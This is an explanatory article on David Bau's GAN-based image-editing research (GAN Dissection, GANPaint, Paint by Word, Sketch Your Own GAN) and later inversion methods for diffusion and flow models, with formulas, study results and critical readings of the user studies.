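# David Bau's interactive image-editing work: GANPaint, Paint by Word and Sketch Your Own GAN

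## How objects are represented inside an image generator

Between 2019 and 2021, the computer scientist David Bau, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked with three teams on ways to edit pictures by changing the inside of the neural network that generates them.

GANPaint was the first of the three tools, presented at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in summer 2019. The user uploads a photograph, picks a kind of object such as a door or a tree, and brushes over the place where it should appear or vanish. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The team was Bau, Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research, William Peebles, Jonas Wulff, Bolei Zhou, Jun-Yan Zhu and Antonio Torralba, who was Bau's supervisor.

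Two years later, *Paint by Word* (Bau, Andonian and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed list of objects with free text. The user marks a region of a generated image and types a description, which can be as loose as "rustic" or "happy dog". The same year, *Sketch Your Own GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2021) changed the generator itself rather than single images. The user draws one or a few sketches, say of a cat in a certain pose, and gets back a generator that makes realistic cats in roughly that pose.

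GANPaint depends on a 2018 finding that some of the numbers inside an image generator track recognisable objects, and that changing those numbers changes the objects. Paint by Word and Sketch Your Own GAN, both from 2021, do not search for such numbers, but they also make changes inside the generator.

### The parts of a generator

All three methods use generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a list of random numbers usually written z, into an image. The discriminator receives an image and estimates whether it came from the training photographs or from the generator. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the original 2014 objective:

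$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that x is a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum and the generator to lower it. The generator can lower it only by making images that the discriminator scores as real. Neither network is given labels for objects such as trees. Engineers usually discard the discriminator after training.

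Bau's team analyzed the Progressive GAN, a generator that Karras, Aila and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). The NVIDIA team started training on images of 4 by 4 pixels and added layers, or steps of computation, for progressively finer detail. The finished generator still runs from coarse to fine. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lists the layer sizes for the version that makes 256 by 256 images. That version takes in a code of 512 numbers and passes it through 15 layers. The first layers each produce 512 grids of 4 by 4 numbers, layer 4 produces 512 grids of 8 by 8, and layer 5 produces 512 grids of 16 by 16. The last layer outputs the red, green and blue values of the pixels.

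Each of those grids is a feature map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. Positions in a feature map correspond to places in the picture because a convolutional layer computes each number in its new grid from a small neighbourhood at the same place in the old grids, using the same calculation everywhere. Enlarging a grid also keeps its arrangement, so the top left of the grid becomes the top left of the picture. One cell of an 8 by 8 map therefore mainly affects one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, with some spillover because the neighbourhoods overlap. This means a brush stroke on the picture can be converted into a set of cells in a feature map.

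The activations, the numbers in the feature maps, differ for every image. The weights, the learned numbers that define each layer's calculation, stay the same after training. Changing an activation alters one picture, while changing a weight alters every picture the generator will make.

### Matching units to objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu, Strobelt, Zhou, Tenenbaum, Freeman and Torralba, 2018; published at ICLR 2019) examines how a generator encodes an object. It splits the generator at one layer, so that the first part computes the feature maps r from z and the second part computes the image x from r. Since x depends only on r, r must contain the information about any visible tree. That information could be spread across all 512 units in a form nobody can use, or it could be concentrated in a few of them.

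Dissection, the first half of their method, looks for units whose activity lines up with a kind of object. The team generates many images and runs each through a segmentation network, a separate model that labels every pixel with what it shows. They then stretch a unit's feature map to the size of the image and keep only the places where its value exceeds a threshold. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions:

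$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

Here r_u^↑ is the stretched map of unit u, and s_c(x) marks the pixels that show class c. The team chooses the threshold t_{u,c} that makes the unit most informative about the class. The numerator counts pixels in both regions and the denominator counts pixels in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

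In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of layer 3 scored 0.34 for tables. Any score above 0.05 counts as a possible match, and scores are limited because a coarse grid stretched over a picture cannot trace the edge of a table. The tables that the unit picked out differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of them, and in layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas.

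The labels agree reasonably well with human judgement. For one layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues collected 3,728 descriptions from paid workers, who agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. Some of the misses occurred because the segmentation network had no word for what a unit responded to, such as white letterbox bars in one case.

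Units match different things in different layers. In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, the first layer's output was entangled, so no single unit matched an object, except for two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units matched edges, colours and materials. The generator therefore determines which objects appear and where before it adds surface detail, a division that GANPaint later used.

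### From correlation to cause

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where trees appear, but an editing tool needs units that remove the trees when switched off. A unit could be active around trees because it contributes to the shade beneath them, and switching it off would leave the trees standing. Several units can also produce the same kind of object. In a 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues examined a unit in a kitchen generator whose activity predicted, with 78.2% accuracy, whether an image contained a large window. Many images had large windows even when the unit had low activity. Since other units can evidently produce windows too, the search is for sets of units rather than single ones.

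Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), compares the experiment to a joke by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes a man's "mother neurons". Afterwards the man cannot describe his mother, though he can still talk about her red dress. Nobody can do this to a person, but a researcher can easily set the units in a generator to zero and look at the resulting image.

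Forcing a set of units U to zero at chosen positions is ablation. Forcing them to a high value k is insertion, where k is the average activation at places that show the object. With x_i for the image after insertion and x_a for the image after ablation, the average causal effect of U on class c is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

averaged over latent codes z and positions P. If the units have nothing to do with trees, both images contain equally many tree pixels and the effect is zero. The team also divides by how common the class is, so that doors and skies become comparable.

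Testing every set of units to find the best one is infeasible, because there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512. GAN Dissection instead gave each unit a weight between 0 (leave alone) and 1 (force fully). The weights started from the IoU scores, and gradient descent adjusted them to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that lowered the weights of unneeded units. The 20 units with the highest weights were kept. The 2020 paper dropped this step and took the 20 units with the highest IoU. Interventions showed that choosing units by correlation in this way worked well enough for a painting tool.

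### Removing and inserting objects

The 2020 paper reports that removing the 20 most tree-specific units from layer 4 of a generator of outdoor church scenes reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Bau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the buildings. That may be right, but later layers could also have filled the gaps after the tree units were removed, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

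Some objects are harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables in conference rooms. The 2018 paper suggests that objects are hard to remove when they appear in nearly every training photograph of a type of room. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require bedroom windows. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

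Insertion depends even more on the surroundings. The team forced 20 door units on at a single cell of layer 4 in church scenes. On a building, a door usually appeared in plausible spots, especially where there was already a window, and its size, angle and material suited the wall. Sometimes an existing door grew instead. The same intervention produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. The team traced the signal through the network and found that it grew until layer 12 and had a much larger effect near buildings than near sky or trees. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short version of the work for a talk, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write that the later layers can block the door, but that they do not know how this happens. The same mechanism that fits a door into a wall also blocks a door that a user may want somewhere odd.

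Units can also cause visible glitches. In about ten minutes, a person looking at the images that most strongly activate each unit found 20 units in layer 4 associated with such glitches. Ablating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. The test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain applies to the generator's bad images and not to its average output. The talk version also reports an improvement, but with different figures (FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and judges preferred the repaired image 79.0% of the time).

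All the pixel counts are approximate because they come from a segmentation network that makes errors. Its average IoU on objects is 23.4%, and it detected sky and buildings inside bedrooms in an older GAN's distorted images.

### The first painting demo and Bau's reasons

The team turned these interventions into GAN Paint, a web demo created by Strobelt. Each button stood for one kind of object and controlled a set of 20 units, according to the *GAN Dissection* project page (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Brushing switched those units on or off under the stroke. The demo worked only on images the generator had made, and visitors chose from a handful of them. A reviewer for TechTalks' *Explainable AI* (2019) erased a large tree and found the replacement a bit unnatural. The reviewer got better results with small trees, but called the interface "very crude and limited".

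Bau had wanted to look inside networks well before this. In April 2017 he announced an earlier method, for networks that classify images, in *Network Dissection* (Bau, 2017). He reported that single units matched human concepts much better than random mixtures of units did, and called the work a step in a longer research programme. In interviews about the demo, he explained why he wanted to let other people reach inside networks too. In January 2019 he told MIT Technology Review (*A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees*, 2019) that handing a task to an AI system means giving it "an enormous amount of trust", and that nobody would want to work with a human expert that way either. A month later he told TechTalks that continuous interaction gives people a better feel for where a network is strong and where it is weak. He also thought that better networks might be easier to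 understand, though he conceded that this was a single observation. The 2018 paper gives some support for the idea. Two changes that made the Progressive GAN's images more realistic also increased, in turn, the variety of concepts its units matched by more than 40% and the number of matching units by 19%.

Another motive for this work was to repair models. In MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*, from July 2019, Bau compared machine learning systems to old television sets that people fix by hitting them, and argued for looking inside instead. That November, MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* reported that Bau was helping an artist use GANPaint when the team noticed that the generator was leaving people out of its reconstructions of photographs. The team had not seen this problem from the numerical score they had been trying to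 improve.

By 2020, Bau was talking more about authorship. According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, published that August, he had left a software engineering career at Google hoping to learn how to build transparent systems that would empower users. "We're like prisoners to our training data," he said in the article, discussing a method for editing a generator's weights so that it would draw horses wearing hats. On the web page for his 2021 thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, he wrote that understanding a network's internal rules lets a human designer set its behaviour directly instead of leaving it to the data set alone.

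## GANPaint: adding and removing objects in a photograph

The 2018 demo could edit only pictures that the generator had made, because only those have feature maps to change. To edit a real photograph, GANPaint has to find feature maps from which the generator would reproduce it, change them, and then restore the detail lost in the process.

Jun-Yan Zhu, who later worked on GANPaint, helped build iGAN in 2016, an earlier system that attempted part of this. According to the survey *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020), iGAN edited a generated version of the photo and then transferred the changes back with an image filter. Bau and colleagues note that systems of this kind handled a single object, such as a handbag, at 64 by 64 pixels. Bau's team wanted to edit whole scenes and get the finished picture directly from the generator.

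### Finding the photograph inside the generator

Researchers call this search for a matching internal representation inversion. GANPaint uses the 15-layer Progressive GAN and searches for the output of layer 4, an array of 8 × 8 × 512 numbers. The paper writes this array as z, the letter usually kept for the latent code, and looks for the z that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|x - G(z)\|_1 + \lambda \sum_{i} \frac{1}{M_i}\left\|F^{(i)}(x) - F^{(i)}(G(z))\right\|_1$$

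Here x is the photograph and G(z) is the reconstruction. The first term adds up the differences in pixel colour. The second compares the two images' features in VGG, a network trained to classify images. F^(i) is VGG's i-th layer, and M_i is the number of features in that layer. The team set λ to 10.

A separate encoder network first estimates z from the photo, and gradient descent then refines the estimate. During refinement, the team adjusted the outputs of layers 1 to 3 and computed layer 4's output from them. They did this because they had no statistics on which combinations of layer-4 values are normal, and working through the earlier layers kept the result within what those layers can produce.

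On images the generator had made, where the true z is known, this search recovered z with a correlation of about 99.9%. On real photographs, the reconstructions were far from perfect. Since the search works so well on generated images, the likely cause is that the generator cannot produce a close enough match for many photographs. The church generator left out people and vehicles, and the bedroom generator left out some decorations.

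The team followed this up with a second 2019 paper, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. Its main finding, according to Bau's web page, is that a GAN sometimes omits whole classes of objects and produces realistic scenes that hide the omission. The paper also introduced a way to measure these omissions, which Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* as an adaptation of FID that compares how many pixels each kind of object takes up in generated and training images.

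A reconstruction can also look good but use the wrong units. Hendrik Strobelt told Digital Trends (*MIT and IBM’s new A.I. image-editing tool lets you paint with neurons*) that inversion might build a door out of tree units. Erasing a tree next to that door could then presumably damage the door too.

### Changing the feature maps

With z in hand, the edit itself is one line of arithmetic:

$$z_e = (1-\alpha_c)\odot z + \alpha_c \odot (s\,p_c)$$

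The letter c stands for the kind of object, say doors. The array α_c has the same size as z, with 1 for each number to overwrite and 0 for each number to keep. It selects the grid cells under the user's brush, in the channels that dissection matched to doors. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The array p_c holds the average activation for doors in each channel, repeated across all 64 cells, and s is a strength setting. Setting s to 0 gives an ablation, which should remove a door, and setting it above 0 gives an insertion, which should add one.

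Suppose the user brushes over a 2 by 2 block of cells, which covers 64 by 64 pixels of the picture, and 20 channels correspond to doors. The edit then changes 4 × 20 = 80 of the 32,768 numbers in z, or about 0.24%. If the average door activation in one of those channels is 3 and s is 1.5, the edit sets that channel to 4.5 in all four cells, whatever it was before. The other numbers stay the same, and the later layers turn the result into a door that suits the wall.

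The same formula can restyle an object. The user picks a reference image, such as one with a tree in autumn colours, and p_c comes from that image instead of the average. For each channel tied to trees, the team took the mean of the positive activations in the reference image, and they set all other entries to zero. They described this as one possible way to copy an appearance and left others to future work.

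### Restoring the rest of the photograph

Feeding z_e into the generator produces the right edit, but the rest of the picture doesn't match the original photograph, because the reconstruction has already lost the cars, the signs and much of the texture. GANPaint therefore builds a slightly altered generator, G′, for each edit.

G′ keeps the original's early layers, which lay out the objects. Only the last five layers, which add surface detail, are open to adjustment. The team left the weights of those layers alone too. Instead, they multiplied the feature maps that the layers produce by 1 + δ_i, where δ_i is an array of small corrections for layer i, with a separate value for every channel and position. A small extra network, R, produces the corrections. R takes no input, starts from random weights, and learns from this one photograph by minimizing

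$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|(G'(z_e) - x)\odot(1-\text{mask}_e)\right\|_1 + 0.1\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2$$

The mask is 1 under the brush stroke and 0 elsewhere. The first term, the matching loss, penalizes differences from the original pixels everywhere except under the stroke, so it does not turn the new door back into bare wall. The second term, the regularization loss, penalizes large corrections. It matters most under the stroke, where there are no target pixels and the picture depends on G′ still behaving like the original generator.

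The team tried retraining the weights of the generator's later layers until they reproduced the photo, but this led to overfitting. The generator matched the photo at the exact z used for fitting, but small changes to z produced unrealistic artifacts, and every edit changes z.

Other researchers had already trained networks on a single image, notably in deep image prior, a 2018 method for filling in and sharpening pictures that starts from a randomly initialized network. GANPaint starts from a generator trained on a large collection of church or kitchen images, so it can use what the generator has learned to add a dome when a user asks for one.

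### The interface

The user picks a kind of object, chooses whether to draw or erase it, and sets the brush size and strength (low, medium or high). A history panel lists the edits, and the user can remove any one of them.

Fitting R takes just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), which is too slow for painting. The team therefore used the refitted weights they had rejected for the final picture to produce the live preview. These weights depend only on the original photo, so the system can compute them once at upload and reuse them for every stroke. The preview has more artifacts but gives a fair idea of the result.

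The generator can still prevent a user from adding an object in an odd place. Antonio Torralba told MIT News that GANPaint is "a drawing tool with a strong personality".

The public demo was more limited than the research system. When PetaPixel covered it in *This App Uses AI to ‘Paint’ New Things Into Your Photos* in January 2020, the demo was low-resolution and accepted only photos of churches. Bau's web page still listed the app in August 2026, but whether it still runs is unconfirmed. The web version needed a GPU on the server, so keeping it online costs more than hosting an ordinary web page.

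### How well it worked

To test the final pictures, Bau's team asked 206 paid crowd workers to compare them with alternatives. The workers saw the original photo and the object to be inserted, then chose the more realistic of two results. They made 1,200 comparisons per method, 60 for each of 20 edited images.

| Alternative to GANPaint | Share of votes preferring the alternative |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
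| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with refitted weights | 33.1% |

The first four alternatives are compositing methods. They cut the new object out of the generated picture and paste it into the photo, but differ in how they hide the seam. Colour transfer only adjusts the colours, and GANPaint beat it easily. Laplacian blending, which mixes the two pictures separately at coarse and fine scales, nearly tied with GANPaint.

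If the 1,200 votes were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the lead of 2.8 points over an even split would be borderline, at about two standard errors. But the votes were not independent, because the same workers judged the same 20 images many times. Suppose the preference varied from image to image by a standard deviation of 15 points, a hypothetical figure but not an unusual one. That alone would add more than 3 points of uncertainty. The safe reading is that GANPaint did about as well as a good blending method on these images. It may still be better in particular cases. In one example, it kept the edge of a new dome crisp against an old building, while the blending methods treated the whole boundary the same way.

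The gaps in the last two rows are much larger, so adapting the generator clearly helped. The team suspected that the unadapted generator's score was, if anything, too high, because the workers saw that generator's own output as the example of what to insert. The refitted weights did even worse than no adaptation, but the test cannot separate the effect of changing weights from the effect of fitting them before the edit. GANPaint fits its corrections after the edit and ignores the pixels under the stroke, while the refitted weights were fitted to the whole photo beforehand.

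All six comparisons are also about realism. They do not measure how often a user gets the object they asked for.

The team also measured how faithfully G′ reproduces an unedited photo, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is given in decibels (dB) and equals 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. Each increase of 6 dB halves the typical error. After 100 optimization steps, the average PSNR was 24.6 dB, a typical error of about 15 brightness levels. Running the full 1,000 steps took longer but raised the average to 30.6 dB, or about 7.5 levels, which is a visible improvement.

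Some failures come from the units. Chairs were still hard to remove. When a user tried to erase all of them from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. Restyling was also unreliable. Trees varied a good deal with the reference image, whereas the team could change the shape of domes but not their colour.

A harder limit is that no brush can add an object the generator never learned to draw, such as a car. Cars and lampposts already in a new photo of a church do survive edits elsewhere in the picture, because the matching loss restores them. The output is also only 256 by 256 pixels. The team expected better generators to reduce both problems, since the method doesn't depend on the Progressive GAN in particular.

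### Reconstructing real photographs after GANPaint

In *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020) also adjusted the generator to fit the photo, rather than keeping it fixed during inversion as was usually done. They used this to restore missing colours and patches as well as to edit.

A year later, *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) responded directly to the warning about weights. It used StyleGAN2, a 2020 GAN whose mapping network turns the latent code z into a second code, w, that controls every later layer. In earlier methods for this generator, using a single w produced a face that could be edited well but looked like somebody else. Using a separate w for each layer improved the likeness but weakened edits such as turning the head.

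Pivotal tuning first spends 450 optimization steps finding the single w that best reproduces the photograph, called the pivot. It then keeps the pivot fixed and retrains the generator's weights for 350 steps so that the pivot produces the photograph. Roich and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board. To limit side effects, they also pick random codes, move a fixed distance from the pivot towards each one, and penalize any difference between the images that the old and new generators produce at those points.

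On 1,000 celebrity photos, the similarity between original and reconstruction, measured with a face-recognition network, was 0.90 with tuning, compared with 0.80 for a single w without tuning and 0.85 for separate codes per layer. Tuning also preserved the strength of edits. The same change to the code turned heads by 14.86 degrees with tuning, 15 with the untuned single w and 11.15 with separate codes. The whole process took less than three minutes per photo, after which the user could make any number of edits without refitting.

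So changing the weights directly can work. Bau's team may still have been right about their own system, because Roich and colleagues used a different generator and edited faces by shifting w, not by forcing activations in chosen grid cells. The starting point also matters. When Roich and colleagues tuned the weights around a random or average code instead of the pivot, the reconstructions were much worse.

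Research on editing has since moved largely to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, usually following a text prompt. For these models, inversion means finding the noise from which the model would reproduce the photo. The standard method, DDIM inversion, runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards. *MDP* (2023) explains that adding noise to the photo instead does not guarantee that the model will reproduce it, because the noise is random.

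This works less well once the model follows its prompt strongly. At each step, such a model makes one noise prediction with the prompt C and another with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(C) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Here w is the guidance strength and is unrelated to StyleGAN2's code. Good pictures need w above 1, according to *Noise Map Guidance* (2024), but this also amplifies small inversion errors, so the reconstruction drifts away from the photo. Ron Mokady, who had worked on pivotal tuning, and colleagues proposed a fix called null-text inversion. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimizes the numbers that represent the empty prompt, separately at each step, until the path leads back to the photo. As in GANPaint, a small correction fitted to one photo compensates for the fixed model's errors.

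The per-photo optimization is partly avoidable. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) replaces the empty prompt with the prompt C. The bracketed term in the formula then becomes zero, leaving ε(C), the same prediction that inversion used. The argument is approximate because it assumes that the two paths have stayed close up to that step. Null-text inversion has still remained useful. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to adjust artistic filters on real images.

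Newer flow models learn a velocity that carries noise to images along nearly straight paths, so they need fewer steps. Inversion methods for them still drift and add computing time, according to *Reversible Inversion for Training-Free Exemplar-guided Image Editing* (2025). One response is to train a network to do the inversion, much as GANPaint's encoder estimates z. *DeepInv* (2026) does this for diffusion models and reports better reconstructions than earlier methods with less computation. Another is to record some of the model's internal features during inversion and reuse them while generating the edited picture, so its layout stays close to the original. *SlerpFlow* (2026) describes several methods of this type and still calls inverting before editing a widely adopted approach.

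FlowEdit skips inversion. According to *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026), each step adds the same random noise to the original photo and to the current edited version. The model then predicts one velocity for the noisy original, using a prompt that describes the photo, and another for the noisy edited version, using a prompt that describes the desired result. The difference between the two velocities updates the edited version. Because FlowEdit doesn't rebuild the photo from noise, it avoids reconstruction drift, but it also produces no stored representation of the photo that a user could paint on.

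## Paint by Word: changing a chosen region to match a text

GANPaint could not offer a brush for "rustic" because the team had no set of units for it. *Paint by Word* accepts any text, so Bau and colleagues needed a way to measure how well part of a picture fits a phrase, and a way to change that part without changing the rest.

### Scoring a picture against a text

The measure came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had released earlier in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

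$$C(x,t) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_t}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

Here e_x is the embedding of image x and e_t is the embedding of text t. The score is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Each training batch contained 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible image-text combinations. Training raised the scores of the real pairs and lowered the scores of all the other combinations. Because the texts were written by people to accompany their pictures, CLIP can score phrases that don't appear on any list of labels.

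Given such a score, making a picture from a text becomes a search for a good latent code:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; C(G(z), t)$$

The generator G keeps the picture realistic, and CLIP measures how well it matches the text. Neither network needs retraining. The artist Ryan Murdock had already steered a generator with CLIP in January 2021, in a program called The Big Sleep, which Bau's team cites. The team asked how to apply the search to one painted region.

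### Keeping the change under the brush

The obvious first step is to black out everything outside the user's mask m before CLIP scores the picture, which makes the score C(x ⊙ m, t). Paint by Word tested this on a StyleGAN2 bedroom, with a mask over the bed and the text "A photo of a purple bed." The search still altered the rest of the room, even though the score depended only on the bed.

This happens because the code w in StyleGAN2's generator sets the strength of each channel at every layer, and each setting applies across the whole picture. The bed and the curtains share one code, so changing it to turn the bed purple also affects the curtains.

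Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator. As in GAN Dissection, they write it as two steps, G(z) = h(f(z)), with the internal representation w = f(z) in between. The part of w outside the mask, w₀, stays fixed at its original value, and the search can change only the part inside:

$$G_{z,m}(w) = h(w_0 + w \odot m)$$

How this works depends on the generator. In BigGAN, a GAN trained on a very broad range of images, w is the feature map output by the first convolutional block. The team shrinks the mask to the size of the map's grid and lets the search change only the cells under it. StyleGAN2's w has no positions to select, so at every layer the team uses the original code to set the channel strengths outside the mask and a new code to set them inside. With this split, the search made the bed purple without changing the rest of the room.

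The split generator can also make pictures that the original could not, since no single code would give a room and its bed two different styles. But later convolutions can still carry a change across the edge of the mask, so the full loss has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,C\big(G_{z,m}(w)\odot m,\; t\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x\odot(1-m),\; G_{z,m}(w)\odot(1-m)\big)$$

The first term rewards a match between the text and the image inside the mask. The second penalizes changes to the original picture x outside the mask. The distance d adds the squared pixel differences to LPIPS, a comparison of network features much like the one in GANPaint's inversion. The setting λ determines how much preserving the background counts.

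The evidence for splitting the generator is mostly example pictures, such as the purple bed. Neither of the two user studies compares the split generator with the ordinary one.

### Why a better score can give a worse picture

The usual way to minimize such a loss is gradient descent, and the team used a common version called Adam. They ran it on the plain search without a mask, using a StyleGAN2 trained on birds and the text "A photo of a yellow bird flying through the air." The score improved quickly and steadily, but the picture got worse, and after several minutes it was full of artifacts and no longer looked like a bird in flight.

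This is an adversarial example, an input that gets a strong score from a network without having the quality the score is supposed to measure. Bau and colleagues point out that both networks were trained to do well on average over many pictures. A search for one best picture can find a rare case where both fail.

They switched to CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which uses no gradients. According to Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each round starts by drawing a set of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution:

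$$z_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

In this formula, m is the centre of the distribution, not the mask, and C is a covariance matrix, not CLIP. C determines the directions in which the candidates spread, and σ determines how far. The method ranks the candidates by their loss and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. It then adjusts the spread to favour directions that have lowered the loss and draws new candidates.

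CMA-ES searches for a region of codes that score well. A narrow spike in the score does little to guide the search, because most candidates sampled around it would miss it. In the yellow-bird example, CMA-ES reached a worse score than Adam in the same time but produced a more realistic bird.

### Drawing birds from captions

To test the plain search with human judges, the team trained a StyleGAN2 on a standard set of bird photographs, without captions or species labels. They then used the search to generate pictures for 500 written descriptions of birds. Paid workers compared these pictures with others made from the same descriptions, and three workers judged each pair.

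| Alternative | Workers found the team's picture a better match | Workers found it more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 65.4% | 89% |
| Adam alone | 66.2% | 75.2% |

With 500 descriptions, the sampling error is about two percentage points at most, so all four results are clearly above an even split.

DALL-E was OpenAI's text-to-image model of early 2021. Bau and colleagues warn against reading the first row as a win over it, because their generator "utterly fails" to draw anything except birds, while DALL-E was built to draw almost anything. DALL-E was also weak on birds. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced the model, reports that it trailed the best earlier system by nearly 40 FID points on this same bird collection, though it came within 2 points of the best on a general set of captioned photographs. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a generator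 never trained on text can follow a description well, at least within one kind of subject.

The second row is more informative about the search method, but it does not test CMA-ES alone, because the winning pictures came from CMA-ES followed by Adam. Gradient descent may therefore do little harm once the search has found a good region, but the study doesn't establish how much the final Adam stage helped or hurt.

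### Repainting beds

The second study tested painting. The team generated 300 bedroom images and marked one bed in each by hand. They made 10 edits to each image, 3,000 in all, using a set of 50 descriptions of colours, textures, states, styles and shapes. Two people compared each edited image with its original, without knowing which was which. Each chose which fitted the description better and, separately, which looked more realistic. The table gives the percentage of edits on which both people agreed.

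| Type of description | Edit fits the text better | Original fits better | Edit more realistic | Original more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.8 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 48.8 |
| Texture | 46.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| State | 40.6 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Style | 37.2 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
| Shape | 31.7 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 27.2 |

Two raters choosing at random would both pick the edit 25% of the time, so the 31.7% for shapes is a weak result, though probably not pure luck. If the five types were equally common, each would have about 600 edits, and both raters would have preferred the edited shape about 190 times and the original about 137 times. Counting each split decision as half, raters chose the edit in 84% of votes on colour and 54% on shape. Among single words, "orange" worked best and "Scandinavian" worst.

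The mask may partly explain the poor results on shape. The team painted over the existing bed, so a bed of a different shape had to fit within roughly the same outline, while a change of colour could leave the outline as it was.

Colour edits fit their text best but looked least realistic. Bau and colleagues found visible flaws in some of them, such as blurred colour. But raters also marked down edits without obvious flaws, such as a gold bed in a cream-coloured room and an ugly bed in a hotel room. The raters may have been reacting to odd taste as much as to bad rendering, and the question they answered did not separate the two.

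Some of the trade-off also comes from the design of the study. An edit that changes nothing visible should get about half the votes on both questions, and only an edit that people notice can look worse than the original.

The split generator probably contributes as well. The shared code that made it hard to recolour one bed also helped the bed match its room. Once the bed and the room have separate codes, only the later layers can make them match.

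### What it could not do

With BigGAN, the team edited more than beds and birds. They changed the style of buildings, added a tent and a dome to outdoor scenes, and made a dog look happy or sad. The training photographs contained no blue fire engines, and although the search could turn parts of a fire engine blue, a whole blue one came out distorted. CLIP can score a phrase that the generator cannot draw, so the generator's training still limited the edits, even without a fixed list of words.

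Paint by Word edits only generated pictures, because the paper treats inversion as a separate problem. In this respect it was less practical than GANPaint.

### Authorship and the work on abstract words

The author list of *Paint by Word* changed between the 2021 text and a revision posted on 23 March 2023. The 2021 text lists Bau and Alex Andonian first, as equal contributors, followed by Audrey Cui, YeonHwan Park, Ali Jahanian, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba. The revision lists Andonian first and Bau last, adds Sabrina Osmany of the Harvard Graduate School of Design as second author, and omits Oliva. A new statement of contributions credits Osmany with the concept and prototype for abstract words such as "minimal" and "rustic", including data sets, experiments and analysis.

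The revision also cites Osmany (2023), *Visualizing Semiotics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, which she adapted from a poster for a 2021 workshop at MIT. Osmany collected 6,400 images from web searches for each of four words: "radiant", "minimal", "evil" and "dense". She trained a classifier to score images for these words, then learned directions in BigGAN's latent space that raise or lower the scores. A setting, α, controls how far to move along a direction.

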